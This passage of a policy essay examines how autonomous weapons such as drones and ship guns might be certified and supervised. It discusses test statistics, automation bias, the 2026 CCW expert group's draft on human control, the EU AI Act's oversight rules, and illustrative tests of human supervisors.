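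| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A good weapon can fail this test. If the drone's true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half what the certifier allows, it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. An 80% chance would require a rate of about 1 in 13,000. Manufacturers would therefore press for a longer test that tolerates some failures, or for a laxer standard.

Cummings says a Tomahawk missile costs a million dollars. At that price, 3,000 live shots would cost three billion dollars. Engineers can save most of that by flying the sensor past targets without a warhead and recording what the weapon would have done. But repeated passes over the same few trucks on a sunny test range are not independent trials. If the drone's success depended entirely on the site, and the engineers used 20 sites, they would have only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound would be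 about 14%.

A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in rare situations. Suppose an ambulance is near the target in 1% of engagements. About 30 of the 3,000 trials will then include an ambulance, and if the drone makes no errors in those 30, the certifier can conclude only that it errs in fewer than about 10% of such cases. The certifier would need thousands of trials with ambulances, and thousands more with surrendering soldiers if the weapon attacks crewed vehicles.

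The certifier also has to decide whether to count errors per vehicle or per patrol. The drone that patrolled 100 square kilometres for 12 hours met about 120 civilian vehicles. If it mistook one vehicle in 1,000 for a radar and attacked it, about one patrol in nine would include a wrongful attack, which sounds much worse than one vehicle in 1,000. The certificate also has to report how many real targets the drone finds, because a drone that never attacks anything would pass every test for wrongful attacks.

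Cummings's comparison with people requires even more work, because testers have to test the people too. If crews attack wrongly in 2% of cases and the drone in 1%, testers need about 2,300 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The result also depends heavily on which people they choose, since Heller's exhausted cadets would be easy to beat. A rested crew with good maps, the same sensors and permission to wait would be a fairer comparison for a drone that does not have to attack immediately.

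In *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, Wood doubts that any simple measure of reliability can justify either strong permission or a ban. He wants to know how a weapon changes the reliability of the whole unit that uses it. A drone with an excellent test record could still make a unit more dangerous if the commander responded by sending the drone into busier streets.

### Enemies, simulators and updates

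Unlike the weather that a driverless car has to handle, an enemy will deliberately try to fool a drone. Cummings notes that researchers had already tricked systems that read street signs and recognise faces. The 3/n bound applies to failures that happen by chance, but an enemy who discovers a failure can cause it again on purpose. If he finds that the drone mistakes a certain arrangement of metal panels for a radar, he can put the panels next to a hospital. Certifiers can hire people to look for such tricks, and Directive 3000.09 already requires tests against an adaptive enemy. But even if a team finds nothing in a month, an army with a captured drone might find something in a year.

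A computer can run millions of simulated trials, which seems to solve the problem of numbers. But in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the diplomats negotiating at the CCW, Stop Killer Robots warned that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. It also asked the diplomats to restore language on reliability to their text.

The warning is plausible for weapons that use machine learning. If a ship's gun fires only at objects above a certain speed, engineers can check the rule directly and use the simulator to confirm that it works. A neural network may respond to the texture of dust or the angle of a shadow, which the simulator may get wrong. Running the simulator longer reduces statistical uncertainty but doesn't correct that error. Simulation can still find failures in complicated weapons, and Cummings's pictures of misidentified vehicles included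 some from a 3D simulator. Such failures give engineers something to investigate, but passing simulated tests is much weaker evidence of reliability than passing outdoor ones.

Software updates complicate certification because a certificate describes the version that engineers tested, and a small change to a neural network may alter its behaviour in situations nobody thought to check. An army that updated its drones every month and repeated 3,000 trials each time would need 36,000 trials a year. It could save money by reusing a stored set of recordings, but developers would gradually learn how to pass that particular set. It could also freeze the software, but that would give the enemy longer to find its weaknesses.

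This problem affects Hua's proposal most directly. Her proposed weapon keeps learning while in use, so it starts to differ from the certified version on its first mission. Her standard of predictability would be easier to meet if the weapon learned only between missions and engineers retested it before each one, but it would then lose some of the adaptability that attracted her to it.

Some events will surprise the designers as well as the commander. Cummings replies that a future weapon might detect a child in the last seconds of an attack and divert to a less harmful place, which people cannot make the same missile do now. This is a good answer for dangers that somebody has thought of, but not for one that nobody tested, such as villagers sheltering in a captured radar truck during a flood. A person could understand that scene without training on it, if she was looking. So an army that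 gives up constant supervision still has good reason to keep a stop button, in case somebody else reports the villagers.

### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage that followed. Elish found that blame could fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator. According to MIT Technology Review, she compared such operators to a "liability sponge".

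A supervisor who misses a friendly helicopter late in a long watch is an obvious candidate for blame, because she had a stop button and did not press it. Meanwhile, the manufacturer keeps its contract and the navy goes on using the gun. Cummings's scheme, which would certify the weapon instead of having a person supervise it, has the advantage of removing her from that position.

But certification could shift the blame to the officer who switches the weapon on. Suppose a certificate is valid only in dry weather, on open ground, with fewer than ten civilian vehicles an hour. If a lieutenant launches the drone on a market day and it destroys a bus, the manufacturer can point out that she exceeded the limit, even though she had no way to count vehicles. A certificate with many conditions protects the manufacturer, but it may leave the officer with hardly more control than the supervisor had.

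Cummings would guard against this by ending the American policy of indemnifying manufacturers against liability for battlefield accidents. Manufacturers would then have a reason to test honestly and to avoid setting conditions that no officer could check, especially if courts held them responsible for unworkable instructions. Liability would help foreign victims less, because they may never learn which company made the weapon and would find it hard to sue if they did. It would also encourage companies to charge more, or to certify their weapons for so few situations that armies used them outside the certificate.

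### Can a certificate replace the supervisor?

A weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a person can still benefit from human supervision if their mistakes differ, because the supervisor may catch some of the weapon's errors. So even if a test shows that the drone makes half as many errors as a human crew, testers would still have to compare the drone alone with the drone under supervision to determine whether it should fly alone. Hua's trials with different operators could supply much of this evidence.

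If supervisors turned out to add nothing, or to do more harm than good, a government could reasonably do without them in the conditions it had tested. Certification would show only that supervision is unnecessary in those conditions, so somebody would still have to check that they hold. Sensors could do part of that work, for example by grounding a drone when rain or jamming degrades its view. An officer could do the rest at launch and at intervals afterwards, which is far easier than watching a screen for 12 hours.

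Under such a scheme, people would still control the weapon in a sense that some supporters of meaningful human control would recognise. Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* reports that an early contributor to that idea described it as "a set of processes and rules, rather than physical control". On this reading, certification could be one way of exercising human control, although Cummings presents the two as rivals.

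The ship's gun is the most likely to be certified, because its rules are simple and its record is long. A certifier could examine how it treats slow aircraft, which are the main danger, and require a speed limit if the results were poor. The drone over the town would probably fail, because it would have to be tested on ambulances, markets, surrendering crews and decoys while an enemy deliberately changed the scene. A supervisor would not make up for the missing certificate, since she would have to catch the errors that the tests could not rule out. An army could still fly the drone with a person choosing each target, and would then have to certify only that the drone hits the target that person chose.

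## The United Nations text of 2026 and duties to counter automation bias

Nobody has yet written the international standards that Cummings's certificates would have to meet. Governments have come closest in the CCW's expert group, which adopted a list of elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026. The list relies mostly on limits that people set before launch. Its drafts did not require anyone to watch a weapon continuously, but they included a one-sentence duty to counter automation bias and left states to work out what it meant.

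### The draft of December 2025

By 18 December 2025 the group had a draft that its members accepted provisionally, on the understanding that nothing was settled until everything was. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (the initials stand for the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures by which states should ensure it:

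- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Commanders can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, with limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
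- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

No measure on this list requires a supervisor to keep watch. The words "and/or" also make the power to intervene optional, although the ICRC had called it an absolute minimum in 2019. An army could therefore even field a drone that nobody can stop, as long as the drone eventually disables itself.

Later, the draft says that states should train operators, give them understandable interfaces, and take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It does not mention vigilance, fatigue or the length of a watch.

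The part of the text that mentions automation bias describes its measures as additional to states' legal obligations. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots, which regards automation bias as a threat to meaningful human control, asked the diplomats to delete that description because it wanted the text to become legally binding.

### Must somebody be able to step in?

The draft final report of July 2026 stated explicitly that human judgement and control need not mean constant direct control. Norway's delegate recalled this on 1 September, when the group debated the passage for an afternoon. The record of that debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), is a machine-generated transcript, so its wording is approximate.

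By then the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had suggested replacement wording. People would exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. Ireland wanted to add that people must remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation.

Singapore objected that Ireland's wording seemed to require constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy. Its delegate argued that threats in air defence arrive within seconds, and a person would probably lack the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack.

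Singapore's argument and the case for a ban both start from the fact that air defence operators have an impossible job. Bode and Watts cite this as a reason for stricter law, while Singapore cites it as a reason not to require a power to intervene. The fact alone supports neither conclusion. Singapore is right about a gun that has four seconds to hit a missile, but a drone that searches for twelve hours may go a long time between attacks, and a person who hears that a convoy is approaching could easily call off the drone.

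Norway replied that Ireland's wording did not require constant control. If circumstances change and the law therefore requires a new judgment, people must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that point. This reading is sensible, and it would probably cover the drone without requiring the impossible of the gun's crew.

Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander who studies a town carefully and then launches a drone that nobody can recall has taken care, but she cannot stop the attack if a market opens beside the target an hour later. A supervisor who has fallen asleep next to a working stop button is not taking care, but she would pass a test of capacity because the button works. Even Ireland's stricter wording would therefore not have dealt with the limits of attention.

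Israel wanted to require less. Its delegate argued that people can exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon, without continuous supervision, and objected to any wording that might require a human determination for each use. The ICRC, which disagreed with Israel on most of these points, agreed that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon, but said it does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack.

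These delegations disagreed about how much people must decide beforehand and whether people must be able to change those decisions later, but none argued that control means real-time supervision.

### What the chair cut

Delegates spent much of the week debating the order of the words "judgment" and "control". Israel had objected to "human judgment and control" because readers might take it to imply ongoing control, so it welcomed the chair's change to "control and human judgment". Pakistan worried that "control" without "human" before it could include a machine controlling itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise wanted "human" attached to both nouns. The United Kingdom supported the change because it regards human mechanisms as only one part of the controls a weapon may need. An automatic speed limit on a ship's gun, for example, is a control that doesn't need the crew's attention.

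The chair's suggestions also left out the limit on the number of engagements, which was a more practical loss. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for the limit back. Norway called it a very practical way to keep a weapon in line with what its commander intended, if the weapon needed some kind of reauthorisation after reaching the limit. The limit would also make the system less dependent on human attention, because a lapse would delay the weapon's next attack instead of letting it go ahead.

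China wanted to drop the limits on duration and area and keep only the one on types of target. Israel, Canada and Finland treated the whole list of measures as examples or options. The ICRC insisted that all the measures were necessary, although their details would vary, and noted that they set no maximum area or duration.

The chair presented a revised draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, he had removed a paragraph that restricted the manufacture, acquisition and transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. The chair did not name the delegations that had objected, and neither did Austria when it complained a week later that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes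 at the last minute.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the successive drafts and the final report. The table follows the provisions that matter most for supervision.

| Provision | December 2025 draft | Later drafts and debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous supervision | Absent | The July draft made clear that control need not be constant |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Present | Still present on 1 September, when China sought to keep only target types |
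| Limit on the number of engagements | Present | Missing from the chair's suggestions of 1 September |
| Timely deactivation and/or self-deactivation | Present | Under debate on 1 September, and not among the cuts the chair announced on 3 September |
| Restriction to military objects | Present | Missing from the July draft |
| Measures against automation bias | Present | Under debate on 2 September, and not among the cuts the chair announced on 3 September |

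The provisions on deactivation and automation bias therefore probably survived into the adopted report, though a late change could have removed or altered either. On 3 September, Armenia thanked the chair for keeping safeguards against automation bias. The chair described the adopted report at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it included control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability measures.

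### Two clarifications before the vote

Shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. The July draft, Norway and the ICRC had all taken a similar position. More importantly, Türkiye holds that the elements should not become a step towards a binding instrument and that they create no new legal obligations, which would make the sentence on automation bias only advice.

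The chair also explained that the group understood its definition of an autonomous weapon to depend on what the weapon can do, whatever main function its designers intended. A drone with an autonomous mode, which the Kargu-2 appears to have, would therefore fall under the definition even when an operator chooses the targets. There is an exception when people have picked a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, but not when they specify only a class of targets and the weapon decides which members of it to attack.

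This definition is only descriptive, and states may change it. But it prevents one misuse of supervision, because a weapon that can attack without its supervisor still counts as autonomous. A supervisor can help to exempt a ship's gun from senior review under the US Directive, but not from the CCW's definition of an autonomous weapon.

### The ICRC's proposals and the November result

In August the ICRC had asked states to keep the July draft as a baseline and add two rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, including any triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC traced this rule to earlier drafts, though the December text had used the looser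 phrase "military objects".

Neither rule depends on a supervisor. The paper does not mention automation bias, and it does not list the text's sentence on automation bias among the essential provisions. That is consistent with the ICRC's preference for limits on use, but the organisation with the most influence on the text did not treat its only provision about the psychology of operators as important.

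The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) records that four days earlier, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. They blamed years of stalemate largely on states that used the consensus rule to block progress. The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year process instead. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

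The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, thought a binding instrument was still possible. But Türkiye and Russia had spoken against new legal restrictions in September, and either could block them in a forum that works by consensus.

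The delay does give states time to decide what their sentence on automation bias means.

### What the duty leaves open

Some states tried to strengthen the sentence on 2 September. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Ukraine asked for "must" instead of "should", because it sees reducing bias as part of the duty to take precautions in attack. Peru preferred "to the extent feasible" to "as much as possible" in the neighbouring paragraph on bias. Mozambique supported keeping both paragraphs, and none of the delegations that spoke that afternoon criticised the idea of countering automation bias.

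The sentence was probably easy to accept because it requires so little. Even if it became binding, with Ukraine's "must", a navy could comply by adding a slide about automation bias to a training course, unless somebody could show that more was possible. The stronger verb would not help much because nobody has said what the navy has to achieve.

The duty also addresses only automation bias, which is one of the reasons supervisors fail. If a supervisor stops watching after five uneventful hours, a navy could argue that this is a vigilance failure, which the duty does not cover. A lawyer could reply that automation bias includes errors of omission. Investigators would then have to establish the supervisor's state of mind from a record that shows only that she did not act.

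A rule about results would avoid this problem. It could require crews to stop a given share of wrongful attacks in a trial, regardless of whether their misses come from trust, boredom or a confusing display. Engineers would need to know the cause afterwards, to fix the problems the trial revealed.

Automation bias can also affect the commander, and the CCW text makes her judgment more important than the supervisor's. Suppose planning software estimates that a search area contains no civilians, and she launches the drone on that basis without looking at recent pictures. She may do this even if she is well rested and has an hour to spare. Moving control to an earlier stage removes the long watch, but not the temptation to accept a machine's output. The experiments on wrong advice, in which people judge a recommendation, fit her task better than the supervisor's.

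The United Kingdom welcomed an American suggestion that linked accountability with automation bias. Such a link could protect operators if it made officers answer for the software and working conditions they impose. It could also harm operators if a court treated an operator's bias as a personal failing because she had been trained to avoid it.

### The European Union's version

The EU's 2024 AI Act also names automation bias. It excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, but it shows how lawmakers might turn the idea into rules. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The design must enable the overseer to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable her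 to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output.

Awareness is a modest goal that a provider could plausibly meet with an on-screen warning, which the overseer might read once and then ignore. Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect on a long watch. His experiment concerned vigilance rather than automation bias, so it does not prove that warnings about automation bias fail, but it is a reason to test them before relying on them.

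In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that the organisations using the systems be held accountable along with the providers.

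Their point about context applies readily to weapons. A manufacturer may deliver an excellent console for one supervisor watching one drone. If an army then has her watch four at once through the night, she will have less time to check each one, and a better console may not make up for the lost time. The UN text has an advantage here because it addresses states. A defence ministry usually decides both what to buy and how crews work, so it cannot easily blame others for either.

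Article 14 also has a rule that does not depend on people being aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The protection this gives depends largely on the checks being separate. Suppose each person wrongly accepts 30% of false matches. If they judge independently, both accept 9%. If the second person sees the first one's approval and half the time accepts the match without checking it, both accept about 20%.

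Two officers could separately assess a drone's search area before launch, one of them without seeing the software's estimate of civilians. No crew could do this while a missile approaches, but before a drone launch it would take a few minutes, and it would counter automation bias at the stage where the CCW text puts most of the responsibility.

### What a better interface can and cannot do

The December draft calls for interfaces that are "understandable" but doesn't specify who has to understand them or when. Puscas's study of interfaces helps answer this by describing the display on the *Vincennes* that made the airliner seem to descend. A reviewer could have found that fault by showing crews a climbing aircraft on the display under time pressure and asking which way it was going. If many of them answered wrongly, the display was not understandable to crews working under time pressure,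 even if its designers found it clear.

The search tasks and prompts that Puscas discusses go beyond awareness, because they change what the operator does during the watch. The operator of the drone over a town, for example, could be prompted to mark every civilian vehicle near a suspected radar before the drone may attack. That would make her look for evidence against the attack, which automation bias stops people from doing. It would also make the drone a weapon that waits for a person, at least whenever she is slow.

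A good interface does not remove the automation conundrum. If a drone is right 999 times out of 1,000, its supervisor gets little practice at recognising the one error, and prompts that keep leading to the same reassuring answer may become routine. States would therefore need to test the crew, weapon and working hours together, because they could not judge from a checklist of features whether the combination works.

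### Three illustrative tests

The following requirements and their numbers are illustrations of how states could make the duty testable, and do not come from any government's proposal.

In the last half hour of a six-hour watch, supervisors must stop at least 80% of the simulated wrongful attacks that testers insert without warning. They must also interrupt fewer than 5% of lawful engagements, so that they can't pass by stopping every attack.

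If testers want 95% confidence that the true detection rate is above 80%, they need 14 seeded errors with no misses, because 0.8¹⁴ is just under 0.05. That is a harsh test, which even good crews would often fail. Allowing a few misses makes it fairer but longer:

| Misses allowed | Seeded errors needed | Chance of passing if crews really stop 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14 | 49% |
| 1 | 22 | 70% |
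| 2 | 30 | 81% |

The errors must be rare, because people detect more signals when signals are common. Each watch would contain one error. Only errors at the end of a watch would be scored, but half would come at other times so that crews don't learn to expect trouble at the end. Thirty scored errors would therefore take 60 watches, or 360 hours, which is 15 days on one console running day and night. If each watch's simulation also includes one genuine missile attack, the same trial can test the limit on wrongful stops, although with only 60 attacks, a single wrongful stop would mean the crews failed that test.

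This is affordable for a weapon that will serve for decades. But it gives an average for the crews tested, so a navy that later sent out less experienced crews would have to test again.

Testers compare how accurately operators classify aircraft with and without the machine's advice. Operators' accuracy may drop by at most ten percentage points from their unaided level when the advice is wrong, and must not drop when it is right.

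The comparison separates automation bias from the difficulty of the task itself. If operators recognise 90% of helicopters unaided but only 70% when the machine labels them as missiles, the machine's influence accounts for the 20-point gap. If they recognise only 70% either way, the problem lies in their skill or their sensors, and warning them about trusting machines would not address it.

Testers would need about 110 cases with wrong advice and as many with no advice to have an 80% chance of confirming, at the usual 5% significance level, that wrong advice lowers a crew's accuracy by less than ten points. This assumes that the crew is right 90% of the time without advice and has no automation bias. Each case takes only seconds, but wrong advice must be uncommon for the machine to seem reliable. If one recommendation in 20 were wrong, the crew would have to judge 2,200 recommendations. The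 same test would suit commanders who use planning software, with more time for each case.

At random moments, on average every 15 minutes, the drone over the town sends its supervisor a question that she can answer only by looking at the display, such as how many vehicles are near the radar. If she does not answer correctly within a minute, an alarm alerts a second person. If nobody answers within another minute, the drone stops attacking until somebody does.

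A supervisor who fell asleep would then leave the drone unsupervised for about 17 minutes on average, when she might otherwise have done so for the rest of her watch. That is still long enough for a wrongful attack, so this requirement limits the damage a lapse can do but does not rule it out. A button would be simpler than a question, but a tired person may press it without looking up.

The ship's gun needs a different version, because if it held its fire when its supervisor missed a question, an incoming missile could kill her and everyone else aboard. The alarm should instead call another crew member and leave the gun on. For both weapons, the questions might also help people stay alert, as Jenkins's short interruptions did in 1958, though he did not test questions of this kind.

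### Who could verify them?

The third requirement is the easiest to check. An inspector can ignore the drone's questions and see whether it stops attacking, or read its records later if the army keeps them. In a joint statement on 2 September, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security suggested that states retain operational logs detailed enough to reconstruct how a weapon functioned. Such logs could show whether a supervisor answered, how many weapons she was watching, and whether her shift was longer than any the testers had tried. The army still could not calculate her true detection rate from them, because it may never learn about some of the errors she missed.

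The first two requirements need trials with real crews, and nobody can run those without the cooperation of the state that owns the weapon. Testers who report to someone other than the programme's managers would be better placed to fail the weapon. An ally that wants to buy it has money at stake and could ask to observe the trials. The legal reviewers whom the December draft calls for could refuse to count supervision as a safeguard until they had seen the results.

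The CCW has no inspectors. Its draft only encourages states to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. The United Kingdom saw this exchange as a way to build international confidence. Türkiye stressed that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Testing supervisors would not reveal either, but an enemy could learn from a published result that, for example, crews miss 30% of errors after five hours. States could avoid this by publishing only the test procedure and whether the weapon passed, and by inviting foreign observers to a test with made-up scenarios.

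Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control, so a binding test would be hard to get through the CCW in the next two years. Armed forces that buy weapons together could adopt one sooner by writing it into their contracts. To win those contracts, manufacturers would have to build consoles on which crews could pass the test.
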